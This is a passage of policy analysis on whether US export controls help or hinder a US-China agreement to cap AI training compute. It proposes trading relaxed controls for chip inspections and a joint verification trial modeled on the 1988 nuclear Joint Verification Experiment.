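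Export controls don't necessarily remove China's reason to join an agreement. Suppose an agreement capped every training run at 100,000 H100s, when American developers could otherwise use 500,000 and controls held Chinese developers to 50,000. The cap would slow China's rival, and at first China would give up only some secrecy. The United States would give up most of its advantage to restrain a country it was already restraining. Scher and Thiergart write that if strong controls and security preserve the American lead, the United States may not need an agreement, at least in the short term. Controls may therefore weaken the United States' reason to sign more than China's.

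Export controls would help verification most if the United States were willing to lift some of them in exchange for inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that verified use could replace some bans on whole countries, which would also let American companies sell more chips. China would then gain something by admitting inspectors. Amodei instead wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end its remote access to data centres. That may give American companies time to be careful, but it offers China nothing in return for accepting checks.

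President Trump has rejected a slowdown, so an agreement is unlikely soon, but the United States and China could still test verification methods together. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 to limit such tests, but it did not come into force until 1990, after they agreed on how to verify it. A similar trial for AI could use one small cluster in each country and models that are already public, so neither side would have to reveal a secret or accept a limit first.
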